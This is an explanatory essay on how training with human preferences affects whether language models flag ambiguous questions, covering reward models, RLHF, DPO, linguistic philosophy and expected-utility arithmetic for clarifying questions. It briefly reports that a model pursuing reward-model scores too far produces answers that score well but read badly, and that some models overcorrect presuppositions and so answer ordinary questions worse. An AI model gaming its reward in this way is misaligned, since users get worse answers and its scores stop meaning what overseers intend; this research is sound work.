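# How human feedback shapes whether language models express uncertainty about ambiguous questions

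## Ambiguous questions and training on human judgements

The question "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has a different answer for each sport that held one that year. In the finals, Spain beat England 1–0 in women's football (England Football, *Spain 1-0 England*, 2023), Australia beat India by six wickets in men's cricket (ICC, 2023), South Africa beat New Zealand 12–11 in men's rugby union (Rugby World Cup, *NZL 11-12 RSA*, 2023), and Germany beat Serbia 83–77 in men's basketball (DW, *Basketball*, 2023).

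When a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets a question like this one, it can pick a tournament and answer, or it can tell the asker that the question could refer to more than one. Which it tends to do depends partly on training with human judgements, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people preferred.

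Ambiguous questions are common. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the portions the researchers checked most carefully, over half of the questions had at least two answers. In the rest, where a single worker handled each question, 47% did. These were search queries with answers in Wikipedia, so the share may well differ for questions to chatbots.

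A reading here means one of the things a question could be asking. A question is ambiguous if it has two or more plausible readings with different answers, which is close to the definition in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025). If Spain had won all four tournaments, every reading would have the same answer, and nobody would need to know which sport the asker meant. Whether an ambiguous question can still have one correct answer is disputed.

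### The possible replies

A model could reply to the World Cup question in any of these ways:

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | "Spain won." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you mean women's football, Spain won." |
| Conditional answer | "If you mean women's football, Spain; if you mean men's cricket, Australia." |
| Clarifying question | "Which sport do you mean?" |
| Hedge | "It was possibly Spain." |
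| Refusal | "I can't answer that." |

A model that guesses silently answers one reading of the question without telling the asker that there are others. If it states its assumption, it gives the same answer, but a cricket fan can see at once that the model picked the wrong reading. Stating the assumption is a form of flagging, which means telling the asker that the question is ambiguous or may contain a typo, with or without an answer. Conditional answers and clarifying questions also count as flagging.

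A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, and it usually does not show that the question was ambiguous. If someone asks who won the World Cup, meaning the cricket one, and reads "possibly Spain", they will conclude that Spain may have won the cricket World Cup. A refusal without an explanation is no more informative about the ambiguity.

Clarifying questions also vary in quality. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity visible in a question's wording from ambiguity that only someone with the relevant knowledge would notice. Its example clarifying questions for the first kind are mostly generic requests to be more specific, while those for the second offer concrete readings to choose from. "Women's football or men's cricket?" is easier to answer than "Could you clarify?", but a model can ask it only if it has learned about both tournaments. Conditional answers are limited by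 length. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* has models produce at most five pairs of reading and answer, and suggests that a clarifying question may be better when there are more.

Studies classify replies differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, gave models a conversation that mentioned, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asked "Why can it fly?" They sorted the replies into answer attempts, hedging, clarification and refusal, a simplified version of the scheme in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024). Their hedging category covers both a reply beginning "if you meant the owl" and one saying "it might be the owl". Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, recorded only whether a reply contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal, so the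 silent guess and the stated assumption in the table would both count as answers.

### Ambiguity, typos and false presuppositions

The World Cup question is ambiguous because the asker didn't specify the sport. A question can also be ambiguous because a word has several meanings. For example, "How long is a football field?" has different answers in London and Dallas because "football" usually means a different sport in each city. The two kinds of ambiguity overlap, since "World Cup" could also be considered a name with several meanings, but the distinction matters little.

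Min and colleagues sorted 100 of their questions by the kind of detail that was missing. In 39% it was unclear which event the asker meant, and in 23% which person or thing, with some questions in more than one group. One of their questions, "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?", could refer to either of two American football players. The answer is 69.5 for the elder and 91.5 for the younger. Su and Cardie add questions that don't specify a place, such as one about a television series that starts on different dates in the United States and Britain.

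Often the asker doesn't know that a detail is missing. Min and colleagues give the example of a search for when the first Harry Potter film came out. The question has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and was released in cinemas on 16 November. Their workers frequently found the second reading only by researching the question, so a person who judges a model's answer without doing that research may see no ambiguity.

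Most typos are harmless. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) includes the query "when does the cannes film festival takr place", which no human reader would misunderstand. But a typo that produces another real word can be misread. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic-centred model, reports a case from an earlier version in which changing one letter in a question about fasting (*al-siyām*) gave the word for "the hunter" (*al-sayyād*), and the model described the benefits of hunting. Its developers adopted a policy of answering the intended question when the model can recover it and asking when it cannot. They single out misspellings with more than one plausible correction, because correcting these silently can change the request.

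"Who scored England's winning goal in the 2023 women's football final?" has a different defect. It has only one meaning, but it contains the false presupposition that England won. A helpful reply normally corrects the presupposition, as *CREPE* (2022) argues against earlier work that had treated such questions as unanswerable. Models often fail to do this. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* that models trained to reason at length before answering left 26–42% of false presuppositions unchallenged.

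How often people ask questions with false presuppositions varies by source. *CREPE* reports 25% for online forums and for several other collections, including research papers and social media. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that most real questions presuppose nothing false and that many benchmarks contain far too many that do. It also shows that models can overcorrect. In the usual method, a model checks each presupposition, but a weak checker rejects whatever it cannot prove, which sharply reduces accuracy on ordinary questions.

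Researchers who build test questions distinguish between these defects. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of faulty prompts, has separate rules for introducing a spelling error, leaving out a crucial detail and treating an unproven assumption as self-evident. Real questions are harder to classify. If someone asks who won the women's football World Cup in 2032, the question presupposes a result that does not exist, but the person most likely swapped two digits of 2023.

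### Uncertainty about the question and uncertainty about the facts

Uncertainty about the question means not knowing which reading the asker intends, while uncertainty about the facts means knowing what the asker wants but not being sure of the answer. Either can occur without the other. A model that reliably names all four 2023 World Cup winners when given the sport has no doubt about the facts, but it still can't tell which winner the asker wants if the sport isn't given. The same model may well be unsure how many people attended the women's football final in Sydney on 20 August 2023, even though that question has only one reading. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" resolves the World Cup question but doesn't help with the attendance, where the model can honestly say "I am not sure". That answer wouldn't help someone asking about the World Cup.

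*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorts questions by whether a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity, gaps in its knowledge or both, then clarifies each question and measures the uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most for questions labelled as ambiguous and least for those labelled as knowledge gaps. The size of the fall varied between tests, from 28% for GPT-3.5 in one to 67% for a small Llama model in another. Clarifying also helped a little with knowledge gaps, presumably because a more specific question gives the model more information.

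Some methods try to separate uncertainty about what a question means (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty about the facts (epistemic uncertainty) within a single model. The model rewrites the question in several ways, each with one fixed reading, and answers every version. If the answers differ between versions but are stable within each, the uncertainty is about the question. If they vary even within one version, it is about the facts. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tries to improve estimates of aleatoric uncertainty.

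A model's factual knowledge also limits how much ambiguity it can notice. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They write W(x) for the set of correct answers to a question x, and M(x) for the subset that a particular model can produce. The question is ambiguous if W(x) has more than one member. But if a model has only learned about the 2016 film, M(x) has one member, and nothing in the model's predictions indicates that there is another correct answer.

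To estimate M(x), Tang and colleagues ask a model for every answer it considers plausible, have it write a more specific question to fit each one, and then have it answer those questions. An answer stays in the set only if the model reliably gives it again. Larger models recovered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of finding them all. So a model that answers without flagging the ambiguity can be leaving out a reading it has available, or it can lack that reading altogether. Feedback that favours flagging could plausibly change the first kind of model, but it would not give the second kind the missing reading.

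Many studies of how language models express uncertainty measure only doubt about facts. Their results need not carry over to ambiguous questions.

### How models learn from human judgements

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a pretrained Llama model continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

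Next comes supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Raters (people whom developers pay to write, score or compare answers) write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. The classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for this step. The contractors were told to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They were therefore most likely to skip the prompts where asking for clarification is the natural response, though they would probably have kept one like "Who won the World Cup in 2023?"

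In the third step, raters compare answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a rater judged better. Raters typically make single-turn judgements, meaning they rate only the next reply, without seeing how the conversation would continue. OpenAI collected such comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives out a number r, a prediction of how highly raters would judge the answer. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula:

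P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between them. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Suppose raters preferred "Spain won" to "Which sport do you mean?" in 73 of 100 comparisons. The reward model would learn to score the unhedged guess about one point above the clarifying question. It would learn the same gap whether the raters' preferences were strong or weak, because each label records only which answer the rater chose.

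Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the original model. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Supervised fine-tuning works on one token after another, whereas the reward here applies to the response as a whole, and the model also gets evidence about which responses to avoid. Since a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, a model that pursues its scores too far can end up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises, on average,

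r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

where p is the probability that the model in training now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that was rare at the start is expensive to make common. If the starting model almost never asks clarifying questions, the reward for asking has to be large enough to cover that cost.

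Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In effect, it replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Ellinger and Groh used DPO with 1,388 pairs, each pairing a wrong reply to a question like "Why can it fly?" with one that named all the possible referents and nothing else. They decided which reply was better by their own definition of a good reply, not by a rater's preference.

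Human ratings are no longer the only signal used for this training. Many developers have a language model judge answers according to written principles or a scoring guide, then train on its labels in much the same way. Whether the judge favours answers that flag ambiguity depends on any guidance about it in the principles and on the judge's own training.

Developers also use automatic rewards for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, or runs its code against tests. If the stored answer to the World Cup question were "Spain", the program would give "Spain won" full marks and "Which sport do you mean?" none.

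## Whether an ambiguous question has one correct answer

A program that stores "Spain" as the only answer to "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" marks "Australia" as a mistake, although Spain won the women's football World Cup that year and Australia won the men's cricket World Cup. Someone chose the stored answer, and whether it is the right one depends on what makes an answer correct when a question has several readings. The correct reading could depend on the literal words, what the asker meant by them, or what a competent listener would understand in the circumstances. Or perhaps no single reading is correct, and the question only has a set of answers.

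Some odder questions separate these views more sharply than the World Cup question does. "Were any mammoths still alive in December?" comes from *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a forum post about questions that give a month without a year. "Who attacked America on September 11th?" comes from a comment on that post. "Are bugs real?" has no missing date, but it is unclear why anyone would ask it.

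| What fixes the answer | Mammoths in December | Bugs | September 11th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal words | "Yes" if any December counts; otherwise no answer without a year | "Yes" | Al-Qaeda and British forces if any year counts; otherwise no answer |
| What the asker meant | Probably "No" | Depends on the asker | Al-Qaeda, for nearly everyone |
| A competent listener's choice | "No" | "Yes", though it may not help | Al-Qaeda |
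| One answer per reading | "No", and perhaps "Yes" | Mostly "Yes" | Al-Qaeda, if only 2001 is plausible |

### The literal words

Judging an answer by the literal words of the question is appealing because anyone who knows the language can do it. Graders in different countries can apply the same standard without guessing what the asker meant, and a model gets no credit for answering an easier question in place of an awkward one.

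This view depends on a distinction that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. Both are talking about Smith, the speaker's referent, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones, the semantic referent. If Jones is at home asleep, the reply is literally false, although it tells the asker what she wanted to know. Kripke's wider point was that working out what a speaker meant doesn't show that the words themselves mean it.

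But the literal words often don't determine which question is being asked. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice considered the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice". A person who knows English but nothing about the occasion can tell that some male either has a bad habit he can't break or has part of his body stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, they also need to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it and which sense of "vice" the speaker meant. Grice treats these details as part of what the speaker said, separate from anything the speaker hinted or implied.

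The mammoth question is also missing a year. If "in December" means "in any December", the answer is yes, because mammoths lived through many Decembers. Some models interpreted it this way. But even taken literally, the word "still" counts against this reading, because asking whether something was still alive means asking about a particular time.

Reading "on September 11th" as "on any September 11th" is even stranger, because the answer would then include British forces as well as al-Qaeda, and nobody who asks the question wants that. Al-Qaeda attacked the United States on that date in 2001, and British forces attacked American troops on it at Brandywine in 1777 and at Plattsburgh in 1814.

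The literal answer to "Are bugs real?" is yes, but nearly everyone who can type already knows that insects exist, so the asker probably means something else. They might want to know whether the insects in a film were real, whether the faults reported in a program are genuine, or whether biologists recognise "bugs" as a group. A question's literal words rule out many readings but rarely leave exactly one, and when they do, it can be a reading that nobody would ask about.

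### What the asker meant

In an earlier paper, *Meaning* (1957), Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions. Roughly, the speaker intends to produce an effect in the listener by getting the listener to recognise that intention. This extends naturally to questions, where the correct answer would be the answer to the reading the asker wanted the listener to recognise.

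This fits the purpose of asking. If a cricket fan asks who won the World Cup, the answer "Spain won" doesn't help her, even though it is true of another sport. It also works when the asker makes a mistake. Keith Donnellan, in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), imagined someone at a party who asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the man's glass contains water, the question is about him, and another guest can answer it.

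But people can't make their words mean whatever they like. In David Kaplan's *Dthat* (1978), a speaker points behind himself without looking, to where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. The speaker was thinking of Carnap, but Kaplan judged that he had said this of the picture of Agnew. If the speaker had pointed and asked "Who is that?", "Spiro Agnew" would be a good answer.

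Intentions can also conflict. In Kripke's example, the asker wants to know about Jones and about the man with the rake, but doesn't realise they are different people.

For search questions, the more common problem is that the asker has no relevant intention. Someone who looks up when the first Harry Potter film came out has probably never thought about the difference between a premiere and a general release. When she types the question, there may be no fact about which date she means. If a model asks her, she will pick one, but she may be deciding then rather than reporting what she already meant.

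The view is most plausible for "Who attacked America on September 11th?", where nearly every asker means 2001. A sincere person who asks about mammoths in December presumably means a particular December, and the answer is no unless they mean one thousands of years ago. Someone who asks the bug question may well mean something definite, but there is almost no clue to it in the wording.

### What a competent listener would choose

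A compromise is to take a question to mean what a reasonable listener would think the asker meant. Jeffrey King defends something close to this for words like "that" in *Speaker Intentions in Context* (2014). On his account, such a word picks out an object only if the speaker intends it to and a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer would recognise that intention. A simpler version ignores what the speaker actually intended and uses only what such a hearer would take the speaker to mean.

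The simpler version fits how people talk. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that ambiguity keeps language short, because speakers can leave out whatever the listener can infer from context. Someone who leaves out details in a question expects listeners to fill the gaps in the usual way, and can't reasonably complain when they do.

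According to *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, people assume that a month without a year means the most recent one. That works for the mammoth example, but the comments contain several exceptions. "What are we doing in January?" is about next January. British listeners take a question about who tried to burn the Houses of Parliament on 5 November to be about 1605, and almost everyone takes a question about an attack on America on September 11th to be about 2001.

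The most recent year therefore looks like a default, which listeners give up when another year fits much better. "Who attacked America" presupposes that somebody did, and most people associate the date with one attack. "Still alive" presupposes that mammoths were around shortly before, which isn't true of any recent year. But no older December comes to mind, so listeners keep the default and answer no.

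Listeners also need to know what kind of conversation they are in. One of the post's other examples was "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" A commenter said that in a history exam this would suggest the Second World War, and the post notes that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on that date in 1941. Another competent reader took "December" in the post's title to mean December 2016, when Obama was in his last weeks as president, rather than the latest December.

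A language model may have even less information, because it doesn't know today's date unless someone provides it. One commenter doubted that this excuses the mistake. The commenter imagined being given newspaper cuttings from an invented country with its own calendar, told the current date, and asked who was king in a certain month. The commenter expected to make many mistakes in such a game, but not about which month the question meant.

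A harder objection is that this view can give the wrong result for an actual person. Suppose a competent listener in Mumbai takes "the World Cup" to mean the men's cricket tournament. Under this view, "Australia" is then the correct answer for everyone who asks there, including a Spanish tourist who meant women's football. Even if she should have been clearer, it's odd to tell her that she got the correct answer to her question. The listener's choice seems better suited to deciding whether a reply was reasonable, and a reasonable reply can still be wrong.

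### How a reader might interpret a typo

For typos, there is a well-known formal account of how a listener could work out what somebody meant. In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (2013), Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi treat language as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker intends one sentence, and a slip of the tongue, a typing error or a mishearing may turn it into another. The listener reasons backwards using Bayes' rule:

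P(intended given typed) ∝ P(intended) × P(typed given intended)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely people are to intend that sentence. The second is how likely someone who intended it is to type these exact words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities you multiply the two factors for each candidate and divide each product by the sum of all the products.

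People seem to interpret sentences roughly like this. Gibson and colleagues showed participants sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked a question about each to test how they had understood it. Many thought the mother had given the candle to the daughter, as if "to" had been left out. Participants were more willing to depart from the literal words when fewer changes would make the sentence sensible, and more willing to assume that a word was missing than that one had been added. They also departed from the literal words more often when the surrounding sentences contained errors, and less often when the surrounding sentences described many implausible events.

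Now take "Who was US president in 1693?" The country did not exist then. The asker may have swapped two digits of 1963, mistyped one digit of 1993 or 1793, or really meant 1693. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Intended year | Prior | Chance of typing "1693" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 63% |
| 1993 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 16% |
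| 1793 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000004 | 6% |
| 1693 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.0000099 | 15% |

The products add up to 0.0000639, and dividing 0.00004 by this gives about 63% for 1963. The prior for 1693 is a thousand times lower than for 1963, but 1693 still ends up at 15% because people who mean 1693 nearly always type it correctly. Adding more candidates, such as 1893, would lower all four percentages a little.

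The result depends on the setting. In a quiz full of trick questions, people might ask about 1693 much more often. If its prior is 0.001 and everything else stays the same, the probability that the asker meant 1693 rises from 15% to about 95%. Gibson and colleagues found the same effect when they surrounded a sentence with implausible ones.

If the asker meant 1963, correcting the typo still leaves an ambiguous question, because two people were president that year. John F. Kennedy was president until his assassination on 22 November, and Lyndon Johnson was president for the rest of the year. There were also two presidents in 1993, when Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush on 20 January.

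The noisy-channel account estimates what the asker probably meant, but it leaves open whether the correct answer depends on that meaning or on the literal words. If it depends on the literal words, the correct answer is that nobody was president in 1693, however likely it is that the asker meant another year. If it depends on the intended meaning, someone who meant 1993 asked about 1993, and 63% is only the model's confidence about which year the asker meant. At 63%, a competent listener might well ask which year was meant instead of choosing one.

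### When competent readers disagree

If correctness depends on which reading competent listeners choose, an ambiguous question has one correct answer only if they choose the same reading. In *AmbigQA* and similar projects, annotators often gave different answers to the same question. Carelessness or a lack of context might explain the disagreement, in which case more care or context could resolve it.

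Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that hope on a related task, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreements very often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context raters saw. They argued that a model should have to capture the whole distribution of plausible human judgements, not just a single label. Barbara Plank argues more generally in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that much of the variation in people's labels is genuine, and that researchers lose information when they treat it as noise around one true label.

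Disagreement about an item doesn't show that it has several correct answers. Two people may disagree because they read a sentence differently, or because they read it the same way but set different standards for what "follows" from it. Only the first kind of disagreement comes from ambiguity. Real questions also differ from the sentences in an inference test because they come from someone with something in mind, who can often say afterwards, "I meant the cricket." If so, the raters who assumed football misread her, however competent and numerous they were.

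Persistent disagreement is therefore a bigger problem for the view that a listener's choice determines the correct answer than for the view that the asker's intention does. If 55 out of 100 competent listeners choose football and 45 choose cricket, it would be arbitrary to call football the correct reading. A majority vote hides this disagreement because it produces the same label after a 55–45 split as after a unanimous vote.

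### One answer per reading

The remaining view is that the question, as typed, has no single correct answer. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov, 2023) describes an under-specified question as having several possible answers, each correct under a different interpretation. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" would have four answers, each correct for only one sport.

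Zhang and colleagues turn this into a definition researchers can use for scoring. They imagine k users who all type the same query x. User i has a question xᵢ in mind and expects the answer yᵢ. A system should satisfy as many of these users as possible in as few turns as possible.

This setup also removes most of the conflict with the view that the asker's intention determines the correct answer. For the cricket fan who types the question, the one correct answer is Australia, but the same words have several correct answers because other people type them with other intentions. This distinction is sensible, and it also covers the person who has never heard of film premieres, whose question has a set of answers until she decides what she means.

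It is hard to decide which answers belong in the set. Zhang and colleagues cite a question about when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The *AmbigQA* annotators marked it as ambiguous, with the answers "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m." But both answers describe the same explosion, so a single reading of the question covers them.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* proposes a stricter rule: a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because no reading makes both Tbilisi and Atlanta correct. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under the same reading. To apply the rule, annotators ask whether two answers could go in one response without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. They then merge answers that form a list, such as the filming locations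 of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, and answers that differ only in how specific they are, such as the peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows.

Applying the rule still takes judgement. Two of the researchers labelled the same 150 queries independently and agreed on 88%, even though they were using their own definition. The rule also applies only once there is a list of valid answers. "Yes" and "No" conflict as answers to the mammoth question, but whether "Yes" belongs on the list depends on whether "in any December" is a plausible reading, and someone still has to consult a competent listener to decide that.

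Some queries have too many possible answers to list. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* uses search queries that include fragments like "what is the", which could continue in endless ways. It treats these fragments as requests that need clarification and doesn't try to list their answers.

### How often search questions have several answers

Most of the figures come from Natural Questions, a large collection of questions typed into Google, and from *AmbigQA*, which reannotated part of it. Zhang and colleagues report three numbers that look hard to reconcile. In NQ-Open, the short-answer version of Natural Questions, about 10% of training questions have several distinct answers, compared with 42% of development questions, which researchers set aside to check a model while building it. *AmbigQA*'s annotators judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous.

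The gap between 10% and 42% mostly reflects how many people annotated each question. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski et al., 2019) provides one annotation for each training question and five for each development question. A single annotator can record several answers by marking more than one passage, but usually doesn't. With five annotators, a second answer appears if any of them reads the question differently.

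The number of annotators can greatly affect whether a question looks ambiguous. Suppose nine people in ten read a question one way, the tenth reads it another way, and each annotator gives one answer. With one annotator, a second answer never appears. With five, it appears about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵), or about 94% of the time if the two readings are equally popular. The same question could well look ambiguous in the development set, which has five annotators per question, but it would look unambiguous in the training set, which has one.

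Both percentages are imperfect measures of ambiguity. Some answers differ only in format, such as the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier in kilograms and in pounds. Some ambiguity may also go uncounted, because the Natural Questions annotators saw only one Wikipedia page for each question and could easily miss a reading covered on another page. When asked which season of *Grey's Anatomy* Meredith and Derek get married in, they gave only season 7. The *AmbigQA* annotators, who could search Wikipedia, added season 5. The couple exchange vows on a sticky note in season 5 and marry legally in season 7, so even the literal meaning of "get married" is open to argument.

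*AmbigQA* presumably reaches 56% partly because its workers searched more widely for answers. The share was lower where a single worker handled each question, so again more people found more answers. But asking workers for every plausible answer also encourages them to include some that few askers would want.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* applied a stricter definition of ambiguity to a sample of 2,000 *AmbigQA* questions, after dropping 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, it relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous questions. So about 605 had been labelled ambiguous before, and roughly a third of those lost that label. The sample was balanced between types of question, so 414 out of 1,679 is not an estimate of how common ambiguity is. But if a third of the original 56% were also relabelled, somewhat under 40% of the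 questions would remain ambiguous, which is still a large share.

Fragments are much rarer. The same researchers searched 10.4 million web queries for patterns such as unfinished sentences and strings of random letters, and found about 124,000 candidates. They checked 6,336 by hand and confirmed 1,511. At that rate, about three queries in a thousand would be fragments, although the patterns will have missed some.

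### The correct answer and the best reply

Suppose the cricket fan types her question and the model replies "Spain won." She was asking about cricket, so the correct answer was Australia and the reply was wrong. But her question doesn't show which sport she meant, and the model and a later rater have only the text. If a football fan had typed the same words, the same reply would have been right.

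Whether a reply is good is a separate question from whether its answer is correct. "Which sport do you mean?" is neither correct nor incorrect, because it contains no answer, but it may still be the best reply. A guess that doesn't mention the ambiguity can be correct and still be a poor reply if the model had no good reason to expect that the asker meant that reading.

People who agree that an ambiguous question has several answers can disagree about how to reply. Earlier systems tried to answer every reading. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposes asking users which reading they want, and provides a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for each. Zhang and colleagues, who also train models to ask, accept that giving several answers might be better when there are only a few readings.

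The best answer also depends on the instructions that come with the question. The mammoth question originally ended with a request to answer in a single word. A commenter on *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* pointed out that a model can't ask for clarification or explain that it lacks information without disobeying that request. "No" is probably the best reply under that restriction, and it would be reasonable even without the restriction.

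A model can sometimes choose a good reply without settling what makes an answer correct. It could answer the question about 1693 by saying that the United States had no president then, and that if the asker meant 1963, the president was Kennedy until 22 November and Johnson afterwards. This reply takes one sentence and answers both the literal question and the most likely intended one.

A rater who has to score "Spain won" for accuracy can't check it against what the cricket fan meant. They can check that Spain won a World Cup in 2023, or they can ask themselves which sport they would have assumed. If raters judge by the sport they would have assumed, one who follows football will mark the reply correct and one who follows cricket will mark it wrong, even though both know who won each tournament.

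## Which reply feedback would reward in theory

Training combines the choices of raters who interpret a question differently, and the reply most of them prefer may not be the one most helpful to the people asking. When the two differ can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### What each reply is worth to the asker

Say that an answer to the intended reading is worth 1 to the asker. An answer to another reading does harm c, because she may believe it. Let p be the chance that she intended the likeliest reading. On average, a silent guess at that reading is worth

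p − (1 − p)c

A clarifying question leads to the right answer whichever reading she intended, provided that she replies and the model knows the answer. But she has to read the question, type a reply and wait, which costs her k. Asking is therefore worth 1 − k, and it beats the silent guess when

k < (1 − p)(1 + c)

If c = 0.5, a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right one does good. At p = 0.7 the threshold is 0.45, so the model should ask unless the extra turn takes away nearly half the value of the answer. At p = 0.95 the threshold is only 0.075, so even a small nuisance makes guessing better.

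More serious harm raises the threshold. "How much ibuprofen can I give him?" could be about a grown man or a toddler. If c is 5 and p is 0.95, asking has a higher expected reward than guessing as long as the extra turn reduces the reward by less than 0.3.

Stating the assumption burdens the asker less than a clarifying question does. Let r be the burden of reading the extra words, and suppose they remove the harm of a mismatch, because an asker who meant something else sees that the reply answers a different question. The reply is then worth p − r, which beats the silent guess when r is below (1 − p)c. With c = 0.5, that threshold is 0.15 at p = 0.7 and 0.025 at p = 0.95. For "Assuming you mean women's football", r is probably below 0.15, but it is unclear whether it is below 0.025.

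This calculation assumes that the mismatched asker gives up. If she types "No, the cricket" instead, she gets her answer, with a penalty of k for the extra turn. Only mismatched askers need that turn, whereas a clarifying question adds one for everybody. A conditional answer needs no extra turn, but everyone has to read answers they didn't want, which carries a penalty of d. The table uses invented penalties of c = 0.5, k = 0.2, r = 0.02 and d = 0.05.

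| Reply | Worth to the asker | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | p − (1 − p)c | 0.55 | 0.925 |
| Stated assumption, never corrected | p − r | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Stated assumption, corrected if wrong | 1 − r − (1 − p)k | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Conditional answer | 1 − d | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clarifying question | 1 − k | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, the conditional answer is best at p = 0.7 and the corrected assumption at p = 0.95. The clarifying question is never best, although it easily beats the silent guess at p = 0.7. It does better when there are too many readings to list, or when a wrong answer wastes more than a few seconds, as a 2,000-word essay on the wrong kind of football would.

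### The value of a clarifying question

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) credit Paek and Horvitz (2000) with using expected utility to choose between acting and asking for clarification. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own test uses shopping conversations in which a model has to work out which item the customer means. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and each question loses 0.1, so c = 1 and k = 0.1. If one question is enough to identify the item, the model should ask whenever p is below 0.95. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking first earns 0.9.

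But in two-thirds of the training conversations they took from real data, the customer's words fit only one item, so asking a question loses 0.1 for no benefit. In a few conversations, the model needs to ask three questions.

The threshold (1 − p)(1 + c) can also be interpreted as the value of the information a question provides. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines this value as the best expected outcome after hearing the reply minus the best expected outcome now. If the reply settles the reading, the outcome after hearing it is 1, while the outcome now is the value of guessing without asking, p − (1 − p)c. The difference is (1 − p)(1 + c), so the rule is to ask when the information is worth more than the reward lost by asking.

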